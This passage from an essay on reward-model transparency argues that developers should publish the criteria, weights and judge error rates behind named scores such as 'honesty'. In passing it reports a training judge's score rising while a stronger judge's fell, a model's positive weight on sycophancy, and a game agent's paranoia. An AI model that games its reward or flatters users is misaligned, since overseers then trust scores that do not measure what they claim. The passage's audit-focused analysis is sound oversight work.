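Gaebler and colleagues have released far more about their reward. An outsider can see, for example, that about 60% of their 329 criteria come from the constitution's sections on avoiding harm and being helpful, and can ask whether honesty should have had more of them. The release doesn't show how Anthropic trains Claude, because the researchers derived their own criteria from the public constitution and applied them to other companies' models. A commercial developer would have to remove users' private information and dangerous material from its logs before releasing them, but it could still publish the criteria and weights and share the responses only with auditors.

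### False assurance

Critics can reasonably worry that readable scores make a developer look more accountable than it is. A chart showing that honesty rose from 0.60 to 0.95 is easy to understand and may be completely wrong. In one of the medical training runs described earlier, the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score fell. A board that saw only the first score would have thought the model was improving. If it had seen a single unexplained reward instead, it might at least have realised how little it knew.

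The best reply is that an auditor can test whether a named score measures what its name says. If a score is called honesty, it should fall when a justified warning is removed from an answer, and an auditor can quickly check whether it does. With an unlabelled reward, the auditor has no expected result to test. People noticed Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy and the game agent's paranoia because the separate values had names.

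This reply is convincing only if somebody outside the development team can attempt the disproof and has a reason to try. When the developer controls the judge, selects the examples and publishes only the averages, the critics are right, because readers are being reassured by scores that no outsider can test. A developer that publishes an average score for a principle should publish the judge's error rate for that principle next to it, measured on responses from late in training, and say who measured it. If it won't let any outsider run the judge, it would do better to publish the criteria and weights without the averages. Outsiders can challenge a badly worded criterion or a weight with the wrong sign, but they would have to take an average honesty score on trust.
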